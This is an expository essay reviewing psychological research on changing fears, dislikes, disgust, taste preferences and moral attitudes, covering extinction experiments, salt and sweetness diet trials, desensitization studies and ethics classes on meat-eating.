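Phobias of spiders and snakes are more common than phobias of electrical sockets, even though sockets are a greater danger to most people today. The American psychologist Martin Seligman explained this in 1971 by proposing that people are biologically prepared to fear what threatened their ancestors, just as Garcia's rats connected tastes with sickness more readily than with shocks. Later versions of this preparedness theory hold that such fears are easier to learn and harder to extinguish. If so, evolution would partly determine which of her reactions Ruth can change.

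Researchers usually test the theory by pairing shocks with pictures of snakes or spiders and with neutral pictures, then comparing how quickly the sweating response to each disappears once the shocks stop. Del Giudice explains in *Åhs et al.’s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness and resistance to extinction* that Åhs and colleagues assembled 23 studies in their 2018 review and counted an experiment as support for the theory if its critical test was statistically significant. This kind of count can easily mislead. If the effect were real but each of 23 experiments had only a 40 percent chance of detecting it because it had too few participants, only about nine would succeed, and the tally would appear to go against a true theory. A fairer test would combine the sizes of the differences, including those that fell short of significance.

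Even a real difference might not come from an ancient fear mechanism. People may instead expect shocks to follow snakes more than flowers, and keep expecting them for longer. Mertens, Raes and De Houwer, in *Can prepared fear conditioning result from verbal instructions*, tested this by telling participants which pictures a shock might follow. In the first of their two experiments, no shock ever followed a picture, and fear of the snake and spider pictures was neither stronger nor slower to fade than fear of the bird and butterfly pictures. In the second, participants experienced the shock with some pictures and were only warned about others. The warning alone produced a stronger initial reaction to the snake or spider. A mechanism that needs direct experience of the shock shouldn't respond this way to a warning, so the second result fits the expectation account better. The first result gives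 little support to either account.

Therapy offers another test. If ancestral fears resist extinction, phobias of animals should respond less well to treatment than phobias of modern things. The 2008 meta-analysis found that the type of phobia made no significant difference to the main comparisons between treatments. In the UNSW researchers' meta-analysis, the type did matter, but which phobias improved most depended on whether the studies measured symptoms or behaviour. The comparison is imperfect because a modern fear, such as the fear of flying, may include an ancestral fear of heights. Still, if preparedness made spider phobia impossible to unlearn, the effect ought to have shown up in these results, and people with spider phobia often improve greatly in one afternoon.

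## Why can dislike remain after the fear has gone?

After a course of exposure, Ruth might hold a spider with a steady pulse and still find it horrible. The people who saw the orange circles likewise still disliked one of them after they had almost stopped expecting shocks. Instructed extinction, in which the experimenter tells people that the shocks are over, tests whether information alone can also reduce fear while leaving the dislike.

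Sweating can respond to such news immediately. Luck and Lipp describe a 1938 study in which Mowrer switched the response on and off by reattaching and removing the shock electrode. In later experiments, the announcement also reduced changes in heart rate and a learned jerk of the finger away from the shock. In some of these experiments, the reaction faded faster over the following trials instead of vanishing at once.

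Luck and Lipp (2015), in *A potential pathway to the relapse of fear?*, tested whether dislike would disappear along with fear. Participants saw two neutral faces eight times each, one always followed by a brief shock and the other never. They rated how pleasant each face was while it was on the screen. The experimenter then told one group that there would be no more shocks and removed the electrode. This group's sweating immediately stopped differing between the two faces in the seconds when a shock would have been due. But these participants still rated the shock face as less pleasant than the safe one, as the uninformed group did, and their dislike faded no faster than that group's over the remaining showings.

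A second experiment measured startle instead of sweating. Startle is a reflex blink that gets stronger when people are looking at something threatening. It is harder to influence by thinking, but the extra startle to the shock face was also gone on the second showing, when the researchers first tested for it. Other laboratories have found startle a little slower to change. In *Effects of verbal instructions and physical threat removal prior to extinction training*, a 2020 experiment, the announcement ended the difference in sweating at once, but the difference in startle seemed to end only after some further experience of the cue without shocks.

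The loss of the sweating response is not very surprising, because people who believe the announcement no longer have a reason to be afraid. The lasting dislike needs more explanation, since the evidence for it comes from self-reports, which people can adjust to suit the researcher.

### What people thought would happen

To check for this, Luck and Lipp gave a separate group a detailed description of the procedure and asked them to predict the results. This group wrongly expected the announcement to make the shock face more pleasant and to leave the bodily reactions unchanged. If the original participants had been trying to give the answers they thought were wanted, their ratings should have improved. The second group was predicting the outcome of an experiment, not their own reactions, but their mistake suggests that people may be poor judges of which reactions news will change.

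Another possible explanation is relief. Startle and sweating reflect how unpleasant something is only when a person is fairly worked up. If the announcement calmed everyone down, these responses might have faded while the dislike remained. Luck and Lipp, in *The influence of contingency reversal instructions on electrodermal responding*, therefore kept the threat in place. They told half of their 149 students that the shocks would now follow the other face. Sweating fell in response to the old shock face and rose in response to the face that had been safe, which a general drop in arousal can't explain. There was also some sign that people came to dislike the old shock face less. This is an exception to the usual pattern, possibly because the other face had become dangerous and made the old one seem better by comparison.

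Much of this evidence comes from a single laboratory. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one successful repetition of *A potential pathway to the relapse of fear?*, which Luck and Lipp ran themselves. In that experiment, some informed participants kept the electrode on, and their results matched those of participants who had it removed.

### Information about the face itself

People will revise an opinion even after giving it eight times, as Luck and Lipp (2017) show in *Verbal instructions targeting valence alter negative conditional stimulus evaluations*. Reluctance to change an answer therefore doesn't explain why the earlier ratings stayed the same. Luck and Lipp again paired one man's face with shocks, but afterwards they told participants about the men and said nothing about the shocks. Some of the 32 students in the first experiment learned that the man whose face had been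 paired with shocks raised money for a homeless shelter and was about to go and teach children in Africa. They learned that the other man was in jail, in one version for setting fire to an elderly neighbour's house. These students immediately preferred the man whose face had been paired with shocks.

In the second experiment, with 34 students, one group heard the flattering story about the man whose face had been paired with shocks, and a dull story about the other man's job and drive home. The difference in liking disappeared, but the difference in sweating remained. When people are told instead that the shocks have stopped, the difference in sweating disappears and the difference in liking remains.

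Not all the results were this clear. In the first experiment, the difference in sweating disappeared too, perhaps because students guessed that the shocks would move to the criminal. That guess can't explain the second experiment, where an unflattering story about the shock face also removed the difference in sweating but deepened the dislike. Each group had about 17 people, so some of these patterns may be due to chance.

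Still, dislike can respond to reflection if the facts concern the disliked thing. Learning that the shocks have stopped gives people no reason to think better of a face, but learning that a man is kind does, and a few sentences about his kindness were enough to reduce dislike. Ruth has been telling herself that house spiders are harmless, which is a fact about what will happen to her. Learning something admirable about spiders might do more for her dislike, although hers is much harder to change than a ten-minute-old dislike of one photograph.

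The remaining dislike could matter for treatment, because people who still dislike the cue after extinction tend to show more return of fear. But changing the dislike hasn't reliably prevented that return. The character stories made no difference to the return of fear. *Reducing negative stimulus valence does not attenuate the return of fear* (van Dis, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments in which pleasant film clips made no difference either. However, Luck and Lipp's review cites one study in which reducing the dislike helped.

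### Snakes, guns and severe pain

In their 2016 review of the research, Luck and Lipp found three exceptions, including dislike and fear produced by very painful shocks. In the 1960s, Bridger and Mandel used shocks so strong that a tenth of their participants refused to go on. In one experiment they shocked some people and only threatened others. After the announcement, only the threatened group stopped reacting to the cue. Most other experimenters let participants choose a shock level that is unpleasant but not painful, so the usual results may understate how persistent a fear can be when it began with something terrible.

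The remaining exception was fear of snakes and spiders, which had persisted after the announcement in six of eight experiments. This seemed to support the idea that people are biologically prepared for such fears. But most of these experiments showed snakes and spiders to one group and flowers or shapes to another. Looking at snakes and spiders for an hour may make people more anxious in general, and so harder to reassure.

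Luck, Patterson and Lipp (2020), in *"Prepared" fear or socio-cultural learning?*, avoided this problem by showing each participant both kinds of picture. In their first experiment, the announcement reduced fear of pointed guns. The second gave inconclusive evidence that fear of snakes and spiders persisted after it. The third compared these animals directly with guns, and the announcement reduced both fears to the same extent. Since evolution can't have prepared anyone for guns, the researchers favour a cultural explanation. Participants acquired these fears during the experiment, so the result doesn't mean that someone could talk Ruth out of hers.

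### A larger experiment with anxious patients

*Timing Matters* (Lipp, Merz and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study by a German team, appears to contradict the finding about dislike. Annalisa Lipp led this study, while the earlier experiments were by Ottmar Lipp. Her team tested 240 people, half of them with anxiety disorders. On the first day they saw a picture of an office with a lamp that shone blue or yellow, and a shock followed one of the colours on five of its eight showings. On the second day they saw both colours in a different room without shocks. One group heard beforehand that there would be no shocks that day. Another heard after the session that there would be none the next day. A third group got both messages and a fourth got neither. Everyone wore the electrodes throughout.

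The researchers report that the message before extinction improved "affective measures" as well as sweating. Informed participants did come to feel better about the lamps than uninformed ones, but this was true of both colours. The gap in pleasantness between the shock colour and the safe colour, which is what the earlier experiments measured, was no smaller in people who had heard the message. The wording of the question may also matter. The researchers asked people how pleasant they felt when they saw the picture, and people who have just learned that nobody will shock them today probably feel better looking at anything. So the result fits a general improvement in mood and gives little reason to think that the message removed the learned dislike. On the third day, the messages had no effect on the pleasantness ratings.

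The effect on sweating was also less clear than in 2015. The message reduced sweating in response to both colours. It didn't significantly shrink the gap between them when responses were averaged over each half of the session, but a finer analysis showed that the gap closed sooner with the message. The message might have been less effective because a night had passed since the shocks, or because half the participants had an anxiety disorder. Informed patients even expected a shock after the shock colour more than uninformed patients did.

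Timing seemed to matter on the third day. People who had received a message after extinction no longer sweated more at the shock colour, but those who had received one only before extinction, or none at all, still did. Lipp and colleagues suggest that the later message strengthened the new memory of safety while it was still forming. A simpler explanation is that people may just have believed the promise that applied to the day of the test. The later message promised no shocks on the third day, and the earlier one covered only the second.

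The researchers then broke the promise by giving four unannounced shocks. Afterwards, people who had heard only the later message reacted more to the shock colour in just one of the three rooms, where extinction had taken place. Those who had heard both messages reacted this way in the original room, as did those who had heard neither. If the later message had strengthened the memory of safety, it is hard to see why also hearing the earlier one would cancel the benefit.

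### Likes and dislikes made by pairing

People can also learn to dislike something without shocks. In evaluative conditioning, they come to like or dislike something because it was paired with something they already like or dislike. Advertisers rely on this when they put a perfume next to a famous actress. *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning* (Hughes, Mattavelli and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in many studies, later showing the item without the thing it was paired with had little or no effect on how much people liked it. A meta-analysis found some weakening, but a substantial effect remained.

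Hughes and colleagues ran seven preregistered experiments with 1,071 people. When participants saw a picture of appetising or revolting food, they pressed a key that made an invented brand name, such as Morag, appear. They also pressed keys in response to Chinese characters, which made the same brand names appear. People came to like the brand and the character connected with the appetising food, although the character had never appeared with any food. The researchers then tried to undo this liking by removing the connections or showing the characters alone, but it generally survived.

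A stronger method is counterconditioning, which pairs the cue with something of the opposite kind. Switching the good and bad foods worked in one of Hughes and colleagues' experiments, but rearranging the connections in other ways worked less well. *Unravelling the neurocognitive mechanisms underlying counterconditioning in humans* cites several studies in which people rated a feared cue as more pleasant right after counterconditioning. The evidence on whether such changes last is mixed.

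Remembering a pairing and thinking it still matters is probably not the only reason people keep a liking. *Unconscious learning of likes and dislikes is persistent, resilient, and reconsolidates* (Pine, Mendelsohn and Dudai, 2014) describes an experiment in which researchers flashed Japanese characters between other images for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for people to tell them apart. Pressing a key after some characters won a small sum, and pressing it after others lost the same sum. The next day, every character led to wins and losses equally often. On the third day, when people saw the characters clearly, they still preferred the ones that had originally won them money, though they had no conscious memory of the wins. The preference disappeared in 19 people whom the researchers had reminded of the characters shortly before the second day's session. This last finding needs repeating,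 because the similar result for fear has replicated poorly.

Pairing can create durable likings, but in studies it has changed existing attitudes and behaviour only slightly on average. Ruth, for example, might try to put herself off lamb chops by looking at pictures of them alongside something repellent. *Evaluative conditioning interventions*, a 2025 meta-analysis, combined 505 effects from 23,845 people in studies of this kind of change. The average effect was 0.21 standard deviations, which puts the average treated person above about 58 percent of the untreated. The effect was weaker after a delay, and larger on indirect tests of people's attitudes than on what they said when asked. There were signs that unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished, so the true average may be lower.

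All anyone knows about an invented brand is the few dozen pairings they have seen. Ruth has eaten lamb for decades, so an hour of unpleasant pictures would have to outweigh all the roasts she has enjoyed.

### Disgust at things people know are harmless

Participants in the shock experiments had reason to be wary until the experimenter told them otherwise. Paul Rozin and his colleagues studied reactions that people have even when they know from the start that nothing is wrong. Carol Nemeroff and Rozin describe the experiments in a chapter of Rosengren, Johnson and Harris's *Imagining the Impossible* (2000). Students preferred an ordinary piece of fudge to one shaped like dog faeces. Many were much less willing to hold rubber vomit between their lips than a clean rubber sink stopper. They also turned against their favourite juice after an experimenter dipped a dead, sterilised cockroach in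 it. *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains* (1986), which first reported the experiments, found reactions of this kind in all 50 people tested.

In one experiment, students watched someone pour sugar from a commercial box into two clean bottles. The students then labelled one bottle "sucrose" and the other "sodium cyanide, poison", choosing for themselves which was which. Many were reluctant to drink sugar water from the bottle marked as cyanide, though they knew both bottles held sugar and admitted that the feeling was unfounded. *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives* reports that some reluctance remained even when the label read "not sodium cyanide" or "not poison".

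Nemeroff and Rozin compare these reactions to magical thinking, in which an image is thought to share the nature of the thing it resembles and contact is thought to leave a permanent taint. Even faint unease is enough to decide between two equally good glasses of sugar water, and many of these students might have drunk from either glass for a small reward. But more information could hardly have helped them, because they already knew all the relevant facts.

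Repeated exposure also seems to work more slowly on disgust than on fear. Zeng, Lv and Zheng (2021), in *Is Acquired Disgust More Difficult to Extinguish Than Acquired Fear?*, conditioned both emotions in one study and found disgust harder to extinguish. Such comparisons are difficult because the two emotions have to start out equally strong. Researchers also often measure disgust by asking how people feel about the cue, and fear by asking what they expect or recording how much they sweat. Some of the difference may therefore come from what was measured, since dislike of a cue can also outlast fear when the cue was paired with shocks. In *Acquisition and maintenance of disgust reactions in an OCD analogue sample*, for instance, counterconditioning completely ended people's expectation of a disgusting picture but only reduced their disgust at the cue.

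Bosman, Borg and de Jong (2016), in *Optimising Extinction of Conditioned Disgust*, propose that looking at a disgusting thing provides the wrong kind of evidence for unlearning the disgust. A person can see that a dog hasn't bitten her, but she can't see that soup contains no germs. *Examining disgust learning through category conditioning* adds that people tend to look away from what disgusts them, so they miss some of the available evidence.

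Bosman and colleagues tested their idea with 133 women, who repeatedly saw pictures of either pea soup or a sausage roll followed by a film of a woman vomiting. One group then took a bite of the real food, another watched an actress eat it while she texted, a third watched her text without eating, and a fourth skipped this step. All of them then went through extinction, in which they saw the pictures many times without the film. Those who had tasted the food showed a relatively large increase in their willingness to eat it, which was still present a week later. The follow-up was an online questionnaire, so it did not test whether they would actually eat the food.

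## Which likings shift through repeated exposure?

The experimenters in the previous sections used repeated contact to remove an unpleasant reaction. Repeated contact also leads people to like some things, such as coffee or a song on the radio, and people get used to new circumstances without anyone arranging it. The size of the effect varies a great deal, and even two basic tastes, salty and sweet, seem to respond differently.

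Three effects of repetition are easy to confuse. Habituation weakens a response through repeated contact, as when a nurse stops feeling faint at the sight of blood, without necessarily coming to enjoy it. Mere exposure makes people like something more because it has become familiar, even if nothing good came with it. In 1968 the American psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of faces up to 25 times each, and they rated the ones they had seen most often more favourably. In hedonic adaptation, a person's happiness drifts back towards its earlier level after their circumstances change. A woman who no longer feels any happier for her pay rise may still prefer the higher salary.

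### A diet with less salt

People who cut down on salt will probably hate their food at first. Beauchamp (2009), in *Salt Taste*, calls the immediate reaction to a low-sodium diet "misery", but his own experiments suggest that it passes. Bertino, Beauchamp and Engelman (1982), in *Long-term reduction in dietary sodium alters the taste of salt*, tested how much salt young adults liked in soup and crackers over two months, then put them on a low-sodium diet for five months and kept testing them. The dieters came to prefer less salt in both foods, while a comparison group that ate as much salt as it wanted did not.

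*Strategies to Reduce Sodium Intake in the United States* (Institute of Medicine, 2010) describes a very small group of dieters who cut their sodium by 30 to 50 percent and took two to three months to come to prefer less salty food. A 1988 study with many more people had similar results.

*Effect of dietary sodium restriction on taste responses to sodium chloride* (Blais et al., 1986) reports a randomized trial in which people salted cream soup to their own taste at intervals over a year. As they cut sodium from their diets, the concentration they chose fell from 0.72 percent to 0.33 percent by week 24. Most of the drop had happened by week 13, and the concentration was about as low at week 52. They also gave higher ratings to weakly salted soup and lower ratings to very salty soup, so they weren't salting less just out of obedience.

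The preference for salt therefore changes a lot, both in what people report and in what they do. It is less clear whether the change lasts, because the people in this trial were still on the diet at the end of the year. The Institute of Medicine says nobody knows how well the new preference survives a return to saltier food. It may not survive for long, since when Bertino's group gave people extra salt, those people came to prefer saltier food.

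NutritionInsight's *Taste buds can adapt to a low salt diet, researchers discover* describes a programme that gradually accustomed people with high blood pressure to less salt. They came to enjoy the low-salt diet more but still preferred salty food.

Another experiment tested whether people add salt at the table when their food contains less of it. Beauchamp and colleagues (1987), in *Failure to compensate decreased dietary sodium with increased table salt usage*, fed 11 students all their meals in a research centre and roughly halved the sodium for ten weeks. The students had a saltshaker and didn't know that anyone was weighing it. They replaced less than 20 percent of the missing sodium. This doesn't prove that they had come to want less salt, because salt on the surface of food tastes stronger than the same amount cooked into it.

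### Six months of sweeter or less sweet food

Public health agencies often assume that sweetness works like salt, so that people who eat fewer sweet things will come to want them less. *The Sweet Tooth Trial* (Čad, Mars and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 180 adults in the Netherlands. For six months the researchers supplied about half of what each person ate. Sweet items made up 7 percent of the supplied food for one group, 35 percent for a second and 80 percent for a third. Participants thought the study was about the colour, taste and texture of food, and only 9 percent guessed its real purpose.

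At each of six testing sessions, participants tasted lemonade, custard and cake in a familiar and an unfamiliar flavour, each at five levels of sweetness, and rated every sample from 0 to 100. The three diets had no detectable effect on how much sweetness people liked or how much sweet food they chose from a breakfast buffet. Once the free food stopped, the low and high groups went back to eating about as much sweet food as they had before the trial, without being told to.

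The sweetener and soft drink industries helped pay for the trial. Nestle (2026), in *Industry-funded study of the week*, objects that the funders have an interest in people not worrying about sweet food, and that there are good reasons to eat less sugar whether or not doing so changes a person's tastes. Her second point is about health advice and doesn't affect the finding about liking. On the funders' interest, the companies could advise the researchers but not overrule them, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. Neither safeguard rules out bias in the trial's design.

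A bigger weakness is that the diets ended up more alike than planned. The high group was supposed to get 40 to 45 percent of its energy from sweet foods but got only 27 percent, compared with 21 percent in the middle group and 14 percent in the low group. People apparently didn't want to eat that much sweet food, which is some evidence of a stable preference, but it also means the trial tested only a moderate change. Čad, Appleton and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management*, accept that results like this one show only that no difference was detectable in these people over this period. Children might respond differently.

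### Why did one taste shift and not the other?

The salt diets may have been more drastic than the sweetness diet, but the reported figures don't suggest a large difference. The review *The Influence of Taste Liking on the Consumption of Nutrient Rich and Nutrient Poor Foods* describes the sodium cuts as severe and says it is unclear whether smaller ones would change anyone's preference. However, it puts Bertino's cut at 24 percent, well below the Institute of Medicine's figure. The low group in the Sweet Tooth trial reduced the share of its energy from sweet foods from about 20 percent to 14 percent, a cut of roughly 30 percent. The comparison is rough because one figure measures a quantity of sodium and the other a share of energy.

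An earlier trial by Paul Wise and colleagues also counts against this explanation. According to *Impact of Nutritional Intervention on Taste Perception*, the researchers told one group to eat 40 percent less simple sugar for three months. Sweet foods then tasted sweeter to them but no more or less pleasant, and they too went back to their old diet afterwards.

The diets also differed in what they changed. Someone on a low-sodium diet still eats soup and bread, but with less salt in them, so she can relearn how salty soup should taste. People in the low-sweetness group received fewer sweet foods, but any chocolate they did eat was as sweet as ever. This might explain the difference, and Čad and colleagues cite two supporting studies in which people changed what they drank and their preferences shifted for test drinks very similar to the ones they had been having. The explanation is plausible,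 but it failed one fairly direct test, a trial they also cite in which people drank less-sweet fizzy drinks for six months and went on liking the same level of sweetness best.

A third possibility is that people are born liking sweetness but have to acquire a liking for salt. The Institute of Medicine reports that newborns are indifferent to salt or reject it, and begin to prefer slightly salty water to plain water at about four to six months. This change may be partly due to maturing taste cells, so the contrast with sweetness is not simply between instinct and learning. Inborn reactions are also not always the hardest to change, since many people come to enjoy chilli despite an inborn aversion to its burn.

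### Vegetables and chilli

Children can learn to like a vegetable by tasting it repeatedly. In 2003 the psychologist Jane Wardle and her colleagues ran a trial with the parents of 156 children aged two to six. Some parents offered their child a taste of one vegetable every day for two weeks, others received a leaflet and nutrition advice, and the rest did neither. The children offered daily tastes came to like the vegetable more and ate more of it than those in the other two groups. Because the advice went to the parents, the trial can't show whether an argument would have persuaded the children.

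Čad and colleagues consider it well documented that repeated exposure to a particular food can make people like it more, though their own trial found no such effect for sweetness. The two findings are compatible, since a child may find it easier to learn to like a single food, such as red pepper, than to change how much sweetness she likes in everything.

Chilli is a more surprising case, because its burn is unpleasant at first. The burn comes from the nerves that detect irritation, and most animals avoid it. Rozin and Schiller (1980), in *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*, interviewed, observed and tested people in Mexico and the United States. They concluded that eating gradually increasing amounts of chilli in food seems to be enough to produce a liking for it. They also found that people who eat a lot of chilli still feel the burn and enjoy the burn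 itself, so habituation, in which the sensation fades, does not explain why they came to like it.

Exposure can't be the whole explanation, though. Improbable Research's *Some chimps like it [spiced crackers] hot* (2010) recounts that in one Mexican village, Rozin noticed that virtually everyone over five or six liked chilli. None of the village's animals preferred it, although they ate it every day in leftovers, so repeated exposure wasn't enough for them, even as part of a meal. The village children also saw their families enjoying chilli. In an interview for WGBH's *How do we grow to like the foods we once hated* (2015), Rozin emphasised social pressure. *Chili pepper preference development and its impact on dietary intake*, a review of 38 articles by Siebert, Lee and Prescott, lists culture, exposure, gender, genetics and personality among the influences on who comes to like chilli.

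Rozin and Schiller also suggest that people enjoy the burn because they know it is a false alarm. They compare eating chilli to riding a roller coaster, where the body reacts as if in danger but the rider knows she is safe. If they are right, knowing the burn is harmless helps produce the liking, but only in someone who keeps eating chilli. Knowing that the danger is unreal isn't enough by itself, since Ruth knows house spiders are harmless and gets no thrill from finding them in her cellar.

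### What medical students get used to

If exposure changes a reaction, the change might be limited to the thing a person encountered or extend to similar things. Disgust is a good test because many different things provoke it. For *Hedonic "adaptation"*, Rozin (2008) gave questionnaires to first-year medical students a few days before they began dissecting a corpse, and again within days of finishing two or three months later. He could match both questionnaires for 47 of the roughly 150 students in the class.

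The students rated how uncomfortable they would feel in various situations, from 0 to 100. The average for touching a preserved dead body fell from 32 to 16, or about 0.7 standard deviations. The average for touching a body that was still warm went from 44 to 49, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Months of handling a cold, preserved corpse had apparently not got the students used to the idea of touching a person who had just died.

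A standard disgust questionnaire gave similar results. Scores for disgust at death and bodily damage fell by about 0.4 standard deviations. The other three scores, for food and body products, sex, and contact with strangers, did not change significantly. The death score covers wounds as well as corpses, so the students may have become a little more tolerant of things they had not encountered, or the drop may come only from the questions about corpses.

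Rozin had no comparison group of students who did no dissection, and he relied on self-reports. Future doctors might well want to appear unshockable, but a student who was pretending would presumably have claimed to be comfortable with warm bodies too. The students also started with lower disgust scores than a group of ordinary undergraduates, especially about death, so more easily disgusted people might have adjusted less, or more.

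Therapy for spider phobia has similarly narrow effects. Rozin cites a study in which half an hour of gradual exposure to a real spider significantly reduced disgust at spiders, but not disgust at food and contamination. This is encouraging for Ruth, who finds spiders disgusting as well as frightening, but getting used to them probably won't help her eat prawns. It would also make sense for animals to learn this way, because one disgusting thing being harmless is little evidence that others are.

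### What people don't get used to

People adapt to some changes in their lives and not to others. According to Rozin, a 1999 review by Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein concluded that no known principle predicts which. Noise is among the changes people don't adapt to. In a 1982 study by Neil Weinstein, people living near a new highway were as irritated by the traffic noise 16 months after it opened as they had been after four months. They had also become more pessimistic about ever getting used to it.

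The best evidence on bigger misfortunes comes from national surveys that follow the same people year after year, because they record how satisfied people were before the misfortune. In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas used such surveys to study 679 Germans and 272 Britons who became disabled. Their happiness fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little afterwards. In 2008 Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee estimated from British data that people recover more, roughly 30 to 50 percent of the loss. Neither estimate supports the popular belief that people who become disabled are soon as happy as they were before.

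Unemployment also has a lasting effect on life satisfaction. Lucas and his colleagues reported in 2004 on a 15-year survey of more than 24,000 Germans. People who lost their jobs became much less satisfied with their lives and then partly recovered, but on average they did not return to their earlier level, even after finding new work. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly to a new spell of unemployment.

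These findings don't show that deliberate exposure would fail, since nobody was trying to get used to being unemployed. Touching a corpse doesn't harm a student, so each session in the dissecting room gives her less reason to be upset. Unemployment, however, keeps producing new troubles, such as another rejected application or an unpaid bill. People who remain unhappy may be responding to these troubles rather than failing to get used to the original loss.

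### When concern fades

People would rather keep some of the reactions that fade with repeated exposure. A doctor does her job better once she no longer minds corpses, but she may do it worse if she also stops minding suffering. Psychologists call this fading "desensitization" and have studied it most often with violent video games.

In a 2007 experiment by Nicholas Carnagey, Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman, students played either a violent or a non-violent video game for 20 minutes and then watched film of real violence. Those who had played the violent game had a lower heart rate and sweated less during the film. This could be the start of lasting indifference or an after-effect of 20 minutes of excitement.

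A longer and more careful experiment found no such indifference. In 2023, Lukas Lengersdorff and colleagues reported on 89 men with no previous experience of violent games, who played either a very violent game or a version without the violence over two weeks. Brain scans and ratings showed no loss of empathy for another person's pain and no weaker reaction to violent images. The researchers had registered the study in advance, and their analysis found evidence favouring no effect, rather than merely failing to detect one. A two-week experiment can't show what years of play might do, and shooting at computer characters may have little in common with seeing real people hurt.

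People can also grow more at ease with harm they cause through their own dishonesty. In 2016 Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and colleagues had 80 people advise a partner about how much money was in a jar of pennies. In some rounds, if the partner guessed too high, the adviser earned more and the partner earned less. Advisers exaggerated more and more as these rounds went on. In the 25 advisers who had their brains scanned during the task, the amygdala responded less to their own dishonest advice over time, and a larger drop predicted a larger increase in dishonesty the next time.

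The researchers interpret this as emotional adaptation, in which lying feels less bad each time, so discomfort restrains people less. But the scans come from a small group in one laboratory, and a weaker amygdala response is only indirect evidence of what anyone felt. The advisers may also have been learning that nothing happened to them when they lied. They would then have expected a bad outcome less, as happens in extinction, but might have disliked lying as much as ever. Even if small lies did stop making them uneasy, they could still have judged, when thinking calmly, that they ought not to tell them.

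## Can argument and conversation change moral attitudes and conduct?

The advisers who exaggerated more and more about the jar of pennies became less honest without anyone persuading them. Moral argument is supposed to make a person first conclude that something is wrong and then stop doing it. Ruth has doubts about eating lamb, but none about refusing state help to immigrants who entered illegally. Researchers have tried to change opinions on both subjects, and in the meat studies they could also check what people bought for lunch.

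### A philosophy class and the lunch receipts

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested whether an ordinary philosophy class changes what students do outside it. They took 1,332 students in four large courses at a Californian university and gave different discussion groups different topics for one week. Some groups read a ten-page article by James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify the suffering caused by producing it. They debated the article for 50 minutes and could also watch a video of factory farms. The other groups did the same with an essay on giving to charity. Cokelet and Singer expected the students who discussed meat to buy less of it, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

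About a week later, 43 percent of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of those who had discussed charity. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts from 495 students who paid with their student cards. They looked mainly at purchases of at least $4.99, which left out most small snacks. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 percent after the class on meat, and stayed at 52 percent in the other groups. The students didn't know anyone would look at their receipts, so they can't have been choosing food to please the researchers.

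The class changed students' opinions more than their meat purchases. The difference in opinion was 0.35 standard deviations, while the drop in purchases was about 0.15 by a common conversion. Students' views on whether factory-farmed meat is unethical correlated only weakly with how often they bought meat afterwards (r = −0.13), accounting for less than 2 percent of the variation in purchases. Among the students with enough receipts to judge, only one had clearly become a vegetarian, and the overall drop came from many students buying meat slightly less often. The drop showed no sign of fading over the following weeks, although the receipts from that period were sparse.

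Rachels's argument may not fully explain the effect. The teaching assistants chose their topics, and all those who chose meat were vegetarians. A likeable vegetarian teacher can make giving up meat look normal and easy. Everyone had the same article to read, but 27 percent of one assistant's students called factory-farmed meat unethical, the lowest share in any group, compared with 59 percent of another's. The researchers also couldn't assign all the students at random. When they sent out $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, 10 percent of the students who used one ordered a meal without meat or fish, whichever topic they had discussed. But few students used the vouchers, so this result can't rule out an effect nearly as large as the one in the receipts.

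The essay on charity may even have backfired. In it, Singer argues that people should give away the money they spend on luxuries, but the students who discussed it were less inclined to say they would avoid such spending than students who had discussed eating meat. They may have resented the challenge or realised how much they would have to give up.

A follow-up study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, tested whether a film adds anything to reading and discussion. All 730 students read and discussed Rachels's article, and half also saw a film with factory-farm footage. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent whether or not students saw the film, so reading and discussion seem to have been enough to change opinions. Meat purchases fell again, from 51 to 42 percent of the larger purchases, and may have fallen further among those who saw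 the film. But the purchase figures come from only 113 students, and the 226 students in the comparison group had not taken part in the teaching and may have differed in other ways.

*Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, 2023) has the longest follow-up. Students heard either a 50-minute talk about how meat affects the climate and health, or a talk unrelated to food. The researchers then tracked more than 100,000 meals. Students who heard the talk about meat chose meat 5.6 percentage points less often, with no sign of a reversal over three years. The Vegan Society's *Eating to Save the Planet*, which summarises the first year, reports that the effect was strongest in the semester of the talk. This is impressive for a single lecture, but it may not reflect a change in values, because a student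 who eats less beef after learning that it could damage her heart already cared about her health.

### Most attempts to reduce meat-eating achieve less

These classes did better than most similar attempts. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) pooled 112 interventions involving about 87,000 people. It included only randomized trials that measured what people ate or bought at least a day after the intervention began. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, meaning the average treated person ate or bought fewer animal products than about 53 percent of untreated people. According to the team's summary, *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, 95 of the 112 results were not statistically significant. When the team added 22 studies that narrowly missed the entry requirements, the overall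 average rose to 0.2, so weaker methods seem to make the effect look larger.

Attempts to reduce only red and processed meat did better, with an average effect of 0.25. But someone who gives up beef may eat more chicken instead, and because a chicken is much smaller than a cow, more animals could suffer.

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, published two evaluations of the meta-analysis in 2025. *Evaluation 1 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"* criticised the team for relying on earlier reviews and Google Scholar instead of searching the standard databases. In *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, Matthew Jané found more serious problems, including guesswork in calculating effects and the exclusion of small studies. For example, when a paper said only that a result was not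 significant, the team recorded the effect as 0.01. If some of those effects were larger, this would have pulled the average towards zero.

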